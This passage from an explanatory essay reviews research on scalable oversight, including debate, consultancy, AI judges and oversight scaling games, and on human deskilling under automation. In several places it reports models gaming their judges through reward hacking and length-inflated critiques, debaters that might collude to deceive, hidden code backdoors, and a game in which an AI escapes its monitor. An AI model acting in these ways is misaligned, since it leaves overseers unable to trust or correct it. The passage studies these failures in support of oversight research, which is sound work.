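Checking less makes sense only if the overseer knows roughly how reliable the AI is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited effort among projects they do with an AI. When workers judge the AI correctly, a better AI improves the joint results, because they can safely spend less effort on each project and complete more of them. When they overrate it, they cut their effort too far, and over some range a better AI makes the joint results worse.

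For example, suppose an AI errs in 10 per cent of results and a worker catches 80 per cent of the errors, leaving 2 per cent of the results wrong. A new AI errs in only 5 per cent of results, but the worker believes it is almost perfect and stops checking. Now 5 per cent of the results are wrong, although the new AI makes half as many errors. If she instead underrated the new AI and checked as before, 1 per cent would be wrong, but she would finish fewer projects than she could.

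Qi and Wang's paper is a mathematical argument and doesn't measure how often this happens. One of their remedies is for firms to correct workers' beliefs about what the AI can do. That requires a good estimate of the error rate, which a firm's own records will understate because they miss silent defects.

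## Can other AI systems help a weaker overseer?

Another AI system might find some of the silent defects that people miss, as the AI auditors did in Deng and colleagues' study of live applications. But the bicycle repair shop owner would have to use the second system's findings without being able to judge most of them. Researchers who study scalable oversight look for methods that let a weaker overseer, either a person or a less capable AI model, reliably supervise a stronger system.

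These methods are hard to test because a researcher has to know whether the overseer reached the right verdict, which is impossible if nobody can judge the stronger system's work. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a workaround called sandwiching. A researcher picks a task that the AI model does better than one group of people but worse than another. The weaker group works with the model's help, and the experts only provide the answers used for scoring. In the repair shop, the owner would use AI to decide whether her site is safe, and a security engineer would grade her decision. A method that brings non-experts up to the experts' level might also work on tasks beyond any expert, but sandwiching can't confirm that.

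Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested this in 2022 by simply letting people chat with a language model. These people answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right, though they may have talked longer about harder questions. Part of the success could therefore come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't, so it will help less as models improve.

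### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious method in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. For the owner's site, a debate might go like this:

1. The owner asks whether a stranger can read her customer list.
2. One copy of an AI model has to argue that a stranger can, and another copy has to argue that nobody can.
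3. Both examine the site's code, which she can't read, and write a short opening argument.
4. Each replies to the other for a fixed number of rounds.
5. She decides which side is right.

Developers can also use debates for training, by rewarding whichever side convinces the judge.

If strangers can read the list, the first debater can give the owner a web address that shows the names when she opens it on a friend's phone. If the list is safe, any address the first debater gives her will fail to show the names, and the second debater can tell her to try it. Either way, she settles a question about code by opening a page. The hope behind debate is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the debater with the true answer an advantage.

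A debate can also give her some evidence that nothing is wrong, which a lone reviewer struggles to provide. Suppose the first debater would find and demonstrate a real leak four times in five, and never persuades her of a leak that doesn't exist. If it fails to convince her, the odds that the list is safe become five times as high. But the strength of this evidence depends on how often the debater would catch a real leak, which she doesn't know.

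The debaters also have to narrow their dispute to something the owner can check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but difficult for the judge to evaluate. If the second debater says the list is safe because of how forty settings interact, the owner won't know which setting to doubt.

### A test with 507 people

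For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people who were not experts in the subjects debated. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners, and wrote ten pairs of claims about each, with one true claim and one false claim in each pair. One pair was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research.

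The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and both wrote at the same time, so neither had the last word. The judges picked a claim and rated their confidence before and after reading the debate. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

Carro and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The consultant had to defend the false claim as often as the true one.

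| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Judges became significantly more accurate with debate but not with consultancy. However, the debate judges started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of their gain may only reflect their low starting point. They finished about nine percentage points ahead of the consultancy judges, but with roughly a hundred people per experiment, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

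The judges' verdicts were still weak evidence. If a judge is right 57.6 per cent of the time, whichever claim is true, her verdict multiplies the odds that the claim she picks is true by about 1.4. The weighted vote multiplies those odds by 1.9. On a different task, programmers judged AI-written assertions without debate, and their verdicts multiplied the odds by 1.5.

Voting helps because judges make different mistakes. If three people are each right 61 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority will be right about 66 per cent of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence helps if the more confident judges are right more often, which they were here. Across the debates in two of the experiments, 61.3 per cent of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75 per cent of those given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Judges were that confident in only about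 a quarter of their verdicts. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from verdicts they had already collected, so nobody has yet tested voting in its own experiment.

Discussing the debate in groups did not make the judges more accurate. Before the discussion, 63.0 per cent of them were right, compared with 62.2 per cent after it. The owner might do better to show a debate to three friends separately and count their votes than to have them discuss it.

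The questions were also simpler than most oversight tasks. Each had two possible answers and required facts rather than many steps of reasoning. Carro and colleagues wrote the claims, and no subject expert verified them.

### Questioning a single chatbot

Consultancy resembles the way most people check an AI's answer, by asking the same chatbot more questions. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy made judges more confident but not more accurate. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments by Khan and others in which judges agreed more often with more capable consultants and became less accurate as a result.

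An ordinary chatbot differs from a consultant that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The chatbot chooses its own answer and is usually right, so a user who simply believes it will do much better than a judge who believes the consultant. Recchia and colleagues therefore tested people under more realistic conditions, telling them that the model was right most of the time but not always.

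In the first of two studies, 192 people estimated the probability of each answer to hard two-option questions before and after a conversation with a version of GPT-4. The model alone got 75 per cent of these questions right. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading them made people more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

Both results are possible because the model was usually right. In a made-up example, if reading both sides raised accuracy by 6 points on the quarter of questions where the model was wrong and lowered it by 2 points on the rest, overall accuracy would not change. The method might still be worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

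In the second study, people read long answers from the model and then researched them online. One group also received research guidance from the same model. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues relate this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. If the coding agent tells the owner that her hosting company is secure, she may look up the company's security page, find it reassuring, and never search for the setting that exposes her customer list.

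Ideally, a judge does not know which answer the AI would choose. The owner can partly achieve this by asking a second model for the strongest case that her site is safe and the strongest case that it isn't before she asks for its verdict.

### When the judge is an AI

Developers would often like a cheaper judge than a person. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI models that were weaker than the debaters. This table shows the models that received no instructions about what to believe:

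| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for the small Gemma model were statistically significant. Most of the models still ended up far more accurate than the human judges. Their training data probably included the facts, so a debate could add little new information, and a persuasive debater could talk them out of correct answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

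Larger panels of AI judges didn't help either. When the judges were copies of one model and discussed the debate, those in the minority tended to give in to the majority. In panels of three, minority judges gave up a correct answer in 25.8 per cent of cases and a wrong one in 17.7 per cent, which is some evidence against the idea that lies are easier to refute than to tell. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a correct answer less often (18.7 per cent) than a wrong one (25.8 per cent), although with panels of three the change could be due to chance. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the different models may not explain the change.

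Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate helps a weaker AI judge. In their version of debate, one model solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees. In the baseline, the model argued for its solution with no critic. Adding the critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge, mainly because the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

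In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But one independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a user can easily copy the method. The owner can ask a second model for one critique of her site. The model is almost certainly better than she is at finding faults in code, so the critique's usefulness depends on whether she tests its claims.

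### Debate as a training signal

Debate might be more useful before a model reaches its users. Wen and colleagues found that training with human evaluators can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. The same can happen when an AI model provides the ratings, because the model in training learns to exploit the rater's mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model earned a reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also learned to argue against the solution as a critic. The judge voted eight times on each problem. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

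The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. With one, the judge's rewards tracked accuracy for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, compared with 72.6 per cent without it and 77.3 per cent for a model trained with the answer key.

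The gain of two percentage points is small, but with the critic the model also stayed near its peak accuracy as training continued. This matters on tasks without an answer key, where developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

The critic could also fool the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words, which also left less room for useful explanation. They think that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge.

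This is the best evidence so far that debate can work as a training method, but it comes from problems with a single correct answer. A model trained this way could make fewer convincing mistakes in its answers to the owner, but she couldn't confirm that from her conversations with it. She would have to rely on the developer's tests.

### How oversight depends on the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight gets harder as the overseen system pulls ahead. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to evade it, and give both players Elo ratings, the system chess players use. If the overseer's rating is d points lower, its chance of winning is

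1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

| Overseer is behind by | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 100 points | 36% |
| 200 points | 24% |
| 400 points | 9% |

These ratings measure skill at the game. Engels and colleagues also gave each model a general rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Greater general ability improves skill at a game only within a certain range. A slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Within that range, the researchers assume that skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability. The line can be steeper for the overseer than for the evader, or the reverse, so an overseer that is 400 points behind in general ability may be much closer in skill at a particular game.

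In one study, AI models played four games against each other. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer while a debater argues for the wrong one. In Backdoor Code, one model hides malicious behaviour in a short program and another inspects it. In Wargames, a fictional AI tries to escape from its company while another model monitors it and a third narrates what happens.

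The researchers then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If a game favours the overseer by 400 points, enough to cancel out a 400-point gap in general ability, a single step succeeds half the time. With an intermediate model halfway between the two, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each step, so it has a 76 per cent chance of winning each one and a 58 per cent chance of winning both. Three steps lower the overall chance to 56 per cent, because the added chance of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

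Engels and colleagues calculated how often oversight would succeed with the best number of steps when the general gap is 400 points:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

If the gap stays the same, the rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. Even the rate for debate is far from reassuring, since a judge choosing at random between two answers would be right half the time. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American requirement that aircraft have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours.

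Debate did best because stronger models made better judges but were no better at misleading the judge. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained much more from general ability than the inspectors did, mostly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. A working backdoor from a stronger model was no more likely to get past the inspector. Even the strongest attackers barely won more than half their games against the weakest inspectors, so the 10 per cent figure seems to come from extending the fitted lines to systems stronger than those in the experiment.

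The games only roughly resemble real oversight. The backdoors were often obvious to humans, and playing an escaping AI in a story is very different from actually escaping. The overseers were all AI models, so nobody knows where the shop owner would fall on this scale. She is probably much worse than her coding agent at inspecting code but much better at judging whether a repair slot is long enough.

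### Can AI models do the judging themselves?

If people are weak judges, developers could leave the final verdict to a strong AI model. This works well when there is an answer to compare with, such as a test result, but the evidence is less encouraging when experts themselves have to use judgement.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

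The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. The others ranged from about 41 per cent upwards, and none was clearly better than guessing. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the leaders on general benchmarks. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

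Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69 per cent of the time, much closer to the human figure.

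The experts' verdicts are an uncertain standard too. Before the discussions and the selection of confident scores, researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 gave a considered opinion, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used little text and no web search. A model that disagrees with a hurried expert may be right, but there is no other standard to judge it by.

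When Anthropic tested automated safety researchers, it avoided this difficulty by choosing problems with public benchmarks, partly because flawed human judgement can let errors through on tasks that are harder to supervise. The owner's site falls between these two kinds of task. An AI can test whether a page loads without a login, but not whether the owner would want her mechanic to see customers' phone numbers.

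### What the user still has to take on trust

As with a human reviewer, the owner doesn't need to trust a second AI much when it shows her a fault, but she needs to trust it far more when it finds nothing. She can ask what it examined, but she would have to trust that answer too.

Shared blind spots are a particular problem in a debate because two copies of one model may overlook the same setting, and then neither will mention it. Engels and colleagues add that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of arguing honestly against each other. Nothing suggests that her coding agent would do this, but a debate protects her only if at least one side tries to win.

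With any of these methods, she still has to think of the question. If she has two models debate whether the payment page is safe, even a perfect debate won't cover the customer list. She could ask something broader, such as what a hostile visitor could do to her site, and let the AI choose which risks to consider. This is probably better than relying on her own list of risks, but she then has to trust the AI's judgment about what matters as well as its ability to find faults.

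She can at least test the reviewer. She could have the coding agent copy the site, fill the copy with invented customers and remove the login check from one page. After confirming for herself that the page opens without a login, she could give the copy to the second model without saying what is wrong. If the model misses the fault, its approval of the real site is weak evidence that the site is secure. If it finds the fault, she knows that it can catch one of that kind, although a fault planted deliberately may be easier to find than one the agent left by mistake.

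## How much must a user understand, and does using the tool wear it away?

To test a reviewer with a planted fault, the bicycle repair shop owner has to know that a customer list should require a login, though she doesn't need to know how to program one. Most people learn this kind of thing by doing the work, but an agent does that work for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, about people who monitor automatic machinery in factories and aircraft.

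### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, but still leave people to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may be out of practice when he has to take over. He also needs more skill than normal at that point, because something has usually gone wrong. His knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.

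If a computer makes decisions better or faster than the operator monitoring it, he can't check them one by one. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and to do that he has to know what acceptable results look like.

Bainbridge thought the automatic plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. She suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on simulators, though simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. Her last irony was that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

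Her operators could lose a skill they already had. The shop owner never could program, so the risk for her is that the agent will keep her from learning. Researchers can find out whether a tool stops people learning by comparing beginners who have it with beginners who don't, but to find out whether it erodes a skill, they have to test skilled people before and after they start using it.

### A game that students built but did not understand

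In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses, in which players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column of a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned half the students to use an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write the page themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

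The students had 50 minutes and did not know that a test would follow. Afterwards they answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it. Some questions were about what the code contained. For others, the students saw a piece of it and had to say what it was for, or how changing it would affect the page.

Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements than those with the chatbot, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions testing their understanding. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with the agent scored lower than roughly 79 per cent of those with the chatbot.

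Balepur and colleagues also measured the students' knowledge of web programming beforehand. Among students with the chatbot, those who knew more built better pages. Novices with the agent handed in code as accurate as the experts', but they understood less of it. A teacher or employer who sees only the finished page therefore can't tell whether the person who made it could explain it.

How much this matters for oversight depends on the kind of question. An overseer does not need to remember which of two equivalent snippets is in her code. Knowing what would happen if the code changed is more useful to her, and on questions about that alone, the students with the agent did not do clearly worse.

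### Extending the game without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features, such as a reset button, and this time everybody used the chatbot. The agent's users did slightly better than the others, which would be surprising if they had understood so little.

Balepur and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. The agent's users started with better code, which was easier to extend, but they knew less about how it worked, so extending it was harder for them. When the researchers compared students whose first pages were equally good, the result reversed and the chatbot's users did better.

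The reversal is weaker evidence than the comprehension scores. Someone who builds a perfect page mostly by hand is probably a better programmer than someone whose agent built it, so matching students on their first page may pair strong programmers with weaker ones. The researchers adjusted for knowledge, but a 12-question quiz can only partly correct for this. For a user who just wants a working page with a reset button, the result without matching is more relevant, and it showed no harm from using the agent.

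How students used the agent seemed to matter as well. The six who sometimes accepted its changes simply by typing the next request averaged 61.5 per cent on the questions, while the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 77.7 per cent. Even those seven scored below the chatbot group's average. Asking the agent to explain the code did not obviously help. The six students who did so averaged 63.5 per cent, though they may have asked because they were already lost. These groups are tiny and the students chose their own habits, so the differences are only weak evidence.

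The students worked on one small game, for course credit, with a model that was old by late 2026. A newer agent would write a better page but give its user little more reason to read the code. Several students said they felt no need to review changes because they could see the page working.

### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested learning more directly. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but had never worked with Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant capable of writing the correct code. All participants then took a quiz on the library without AI.

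The engineers with the AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill an overseer most needs. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and probably learned from fixing them. Those with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving was small partly because some of them spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

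Some users still learned a good deal. Those who asked about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged 65 per cent or more on the quiz, while those who handed the writing or debugging to the tool averaged under 40. As in the game experiment, people chose how to use the tool, so the more curious ones might have scored well with any method. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the study doesn't show how much either group remembered a month later.

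In both experiments, people who were learning something new learned less of it, but no one was shown to lose a skill they already had. The results suggest that the shop owner could run her site for years without getting any better at judging it, unless she sets out to learn.

### Nineteen colonoscopists

The best-known evidence of a skill fading comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors then used it in some examinations and not in others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

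| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had learned the skill. Yet their detection rate in examinations without AI fell by 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). One plausible explanation is that they had got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when none could appear.

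Other explanations are hard to exclude, because the comparison between the two periods was not randomized. The patients may have differed. The doctors were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period compared with 795 in the earlier one, and doctors find less when they hurry. The bottom row of the table shows that detection with AI was also lower than it had been before AI arrived, although most trials find that such systems raise it. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or something besides their skill had changed.

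Three months is also a short time for experts to forget what they learned over thousands of examinations. A change of habit seems more likely than a loss of ability, and a habit might be quick to reverse. Budzyń and colleagues did not test whether detection recovered after doctors had worked without AI for a while.

Similarly, if the shop owner's site starts estimating repair times and she stops thinking about them, she could gradually lose her ability to judge whether a booking slot is long enough.

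### Experts who lose track of their own work

Experts who have lost no skill can also fail to understand a piece of work because there is too much of it. Staff at companies that build AI models have begun to report this problem themselves.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude. Some already worried about what the company calls the paradox of supervision, in which they need coding skills to supervise Claude but using Claude may weaken those skills. One senior engineer mostly used AI where he knew what the answer should look like, and said he had that ability because he had learned software engineering "the hard way". Bainbridge's plant operators were in the same position. Another engineer admitted that his skills were fading but was unbothered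 because they "could come back if they ever needed to".

Delegation grew quickly after that. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software as of May 2026, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Human review had become a bottleneck. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

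Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote the company's definition of leading, which is completing most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. They point out that the human can do all three without understanding the output.

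Nobody could read everything these agents do. About 30,000 were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Software flagged about 100,000 records of their work each week for further automated review, and passed about 50 of the most urgent cases to people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output.

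Bodkin and colleagues quote similar accounts from staff at OpenAI. The researcher Daniel Selsam wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague who posts as roon said that people there were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier, but now had to ask another copy of the model to read it for them.

These are only a handful of remarks, and both companies profit from the impression that their models do a great deal. Someone who has stopped reading code may still understand the design well. There may also be good reasons to read less code. Anthropic found that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website, bugs that very good engineers had missed.

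Public data give somewhat firmer evidence. Bodkin and colleagues examined code changes from 224 organisations that develop AI, using data from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183 per cent. For code without detectable AI use, the share of changes that another person reviewed stayed at about 80 per cent. But the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of its earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for the rest.

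From these figures, reviewers appear to write about as many comments as before, but across nearly three times as much code. They may be commenting less per line because they are paying less attention, or because the code is wordier or has fewer faults. Bodkin and colleagues treat comments only as a rough indicator and say no published measure shows whether staff at the leading laboratories understand what their agents produce.

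Bainbridge's point about later generations may also apply here. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that junior staff fell from 27 per cent of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 to 9 per cent by mid-2026. Today's senior engineers learned to judge code by writing it as juniors. If other companies hire the same way, it's unclear where their successors will learn to do so.

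### A minimum level of understanding

Nobody needs to understand everything, so it would help to know how little is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum for each job, below which a person can still press the approve button but can no longer oversee anything. They call it the cognitive integrity threshold. It consists of three abilities, and they argue that strength in one can't make up for the lack of another:

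- Verification means trying to prove an output wrong, for example by looking for contradictions, instead of accepting it because it reads well.
- Reconstruction means working out the reasoning again under time pressure when something has failed, including what depends on what and which assumptions matter.
- Boundary awareness means recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stopping or calling for help.

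This is less than the ability to do the work. Lin and colleagues don't expect programmers to remember the exact spelling of commands, or doctors to make every diagnosis without AI. But a programmer should be able to say what must always be true of the software, how it could fail and why it is designed the way it is.

To apply the idea, an organisation writes down what the responsible person must understand, how to check that they still do, and what it would look like if they no longer did. The checks take place without AI help, because an explanation that the person reads off a screen shows nothing about what they could do if the tool were wrong or unavailable. A software team might plant a bug and ask the programmer to find it. For the shop owner, the checks could look like this:

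| Ability | What she might have to do without AI |
|---|---|
| Verification | Find a wrong deposit and a double booking in a test copy of her site |
| Reconstruction | Explain what has to happen between a customer's payment and the booking's appearance in her diary |
| Boundary awareness | Say which of five problems she can leave until Monday and which mean taking the site offline now |

She would probably meet the threshold for bookings and payments but not for database access. Lin and colleagues suggest three options when someone can't meet it: redesign the tool so that its user stays involved, narrow the person's role, or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it.

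Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight collapses suddenly once understanding falls past a critical point. While everything works, the tool makes up for what its user has forgotten, and only an unusual failure reveals how much is missing. This reasonably explains why nobody notices the decline, but it doesn't establish that such a point exists, and Lin and colleagues offer no measurements of one. In the experiments on spotting errors, people with more skill mostly caught somewhat more, and nobody found a skill level below which people caught none. The threshold is perhaps best read as a standard that somebody has to set, like the pass mark in a driving test.

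They consider the objection that better AI will make human understanding unnecessary, but reply that when failures are rarer, people get less practice and are less prepared when one happens. This repeats Bainbridge's last irony. The argument is persuasive where a rare failure would be a disaster, but less so where a shop would lose one booking.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of a minimum into a procedure for companies that use AI to build more AI. Most audits examine a product or the process behind it. A comprehension audit examines whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it, rather like the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. It has six stages:

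1. Independent experts spend time inside the company, learning its systems as a new engineer would.
2. They follow the work as it proceeds and watch for signs of inattention, such as shrinking code reviews.
3. They select pieces of work to audit, some at random and some because they look important or poorly reviewed. One piece may include hundreds of separate changes by agents.
4. They study the work and then, at short notice, question the people responsible for it, perhaps for 90 minutes. They grade the result as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
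5. After a failure, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until the team has repaired the gap. The team can appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.
6. The auditors publish trends and adjust their standards.

During the questioning, the staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. They must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and why they made their decisions. Good familiarity with the experimental results is enough. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can. No one has to know everything, but at least one person in the room must be able to answer each important question.

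Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases. One team describes the overall design well but fails when asked a deeper follow-up question. The other took a shortcut under deadline pressure but passes because it can explain exactly what it put off. The audit grades understanding, so a team can pass with imperfect work.

Auditors can't examine everything, so they rely on sampling. If a share f of all work would fail, then n random audits find at least one failure with probability

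1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits every three months would almost certainly reveal the problem if a quarter of a company's work were beyond its own staff. They would miss it about four times in ten if only one piece of work in twenty were. Like other spot checks, the audits are better at revealing a general decline than a single badly understood component.

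No company has tried it yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. Staff might cram for an audit, so they get little notice. Auditors might go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the auditors in the pilot found no gaps, that could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audit is bad at finding gaps.

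A more basic objection is that AI reviewers could do the checking, so it wouldn't matter whether people understand. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate by itself, and that until someone does, a person's approval is meaningful only if they understand what they are approving. But a team that can explain its code may still have missed a bug in it. An audit tests whether teams meet a condition for good oversight, but nobody has yet measured how much safer the work becomes when they do.

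The procedure is far too demanding for a repair shop, but a much smaller version would take the owner half an hour. A friend who runs an online shop could ask her, with the chatbot closed, what her site stores about customers, who can see it, and what happens to the deposit if someone cancels on the day. She could then take any questions she can't answer to a developer.

### Technologies that people use without understanding them

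Most people use lifts and card payments safely every day without being able to explain how they work. Programmers long ago stopped reading the machine instructions that their computers carry out, and trust a compiler to translate their code into those instructions. Some of the engineers Anthropic interviewed see AI as the next step, with English as the new programming language. One compared Claude to a map app, which he first used only for unfamiliar routes and now followed on his daily commute.

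The comparison with the map app holds for much everyday use of AI. A driver who knows nothing about route-finding still notices if she ends up in the wrong place, and a slow route delays her by only ten minutes. She doesn't have to understand the app because she can see its failures and they do little harm. Similarly, someone who asks for a pancake recipe or a birthday poem will soon know whether it is any good, and loses little if it isn't.

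Lifts and compilers are different because their failures can be hidden or dangerous. People can use them without understanding them because somebody else does. Engineers design and inspect lifts, and compilers have the protection of being standard products, which a newly written booking site lacks. A lift passenger only uses the lift, but the shop owner also has to oversee the site unless she finds someone else to inspect it.

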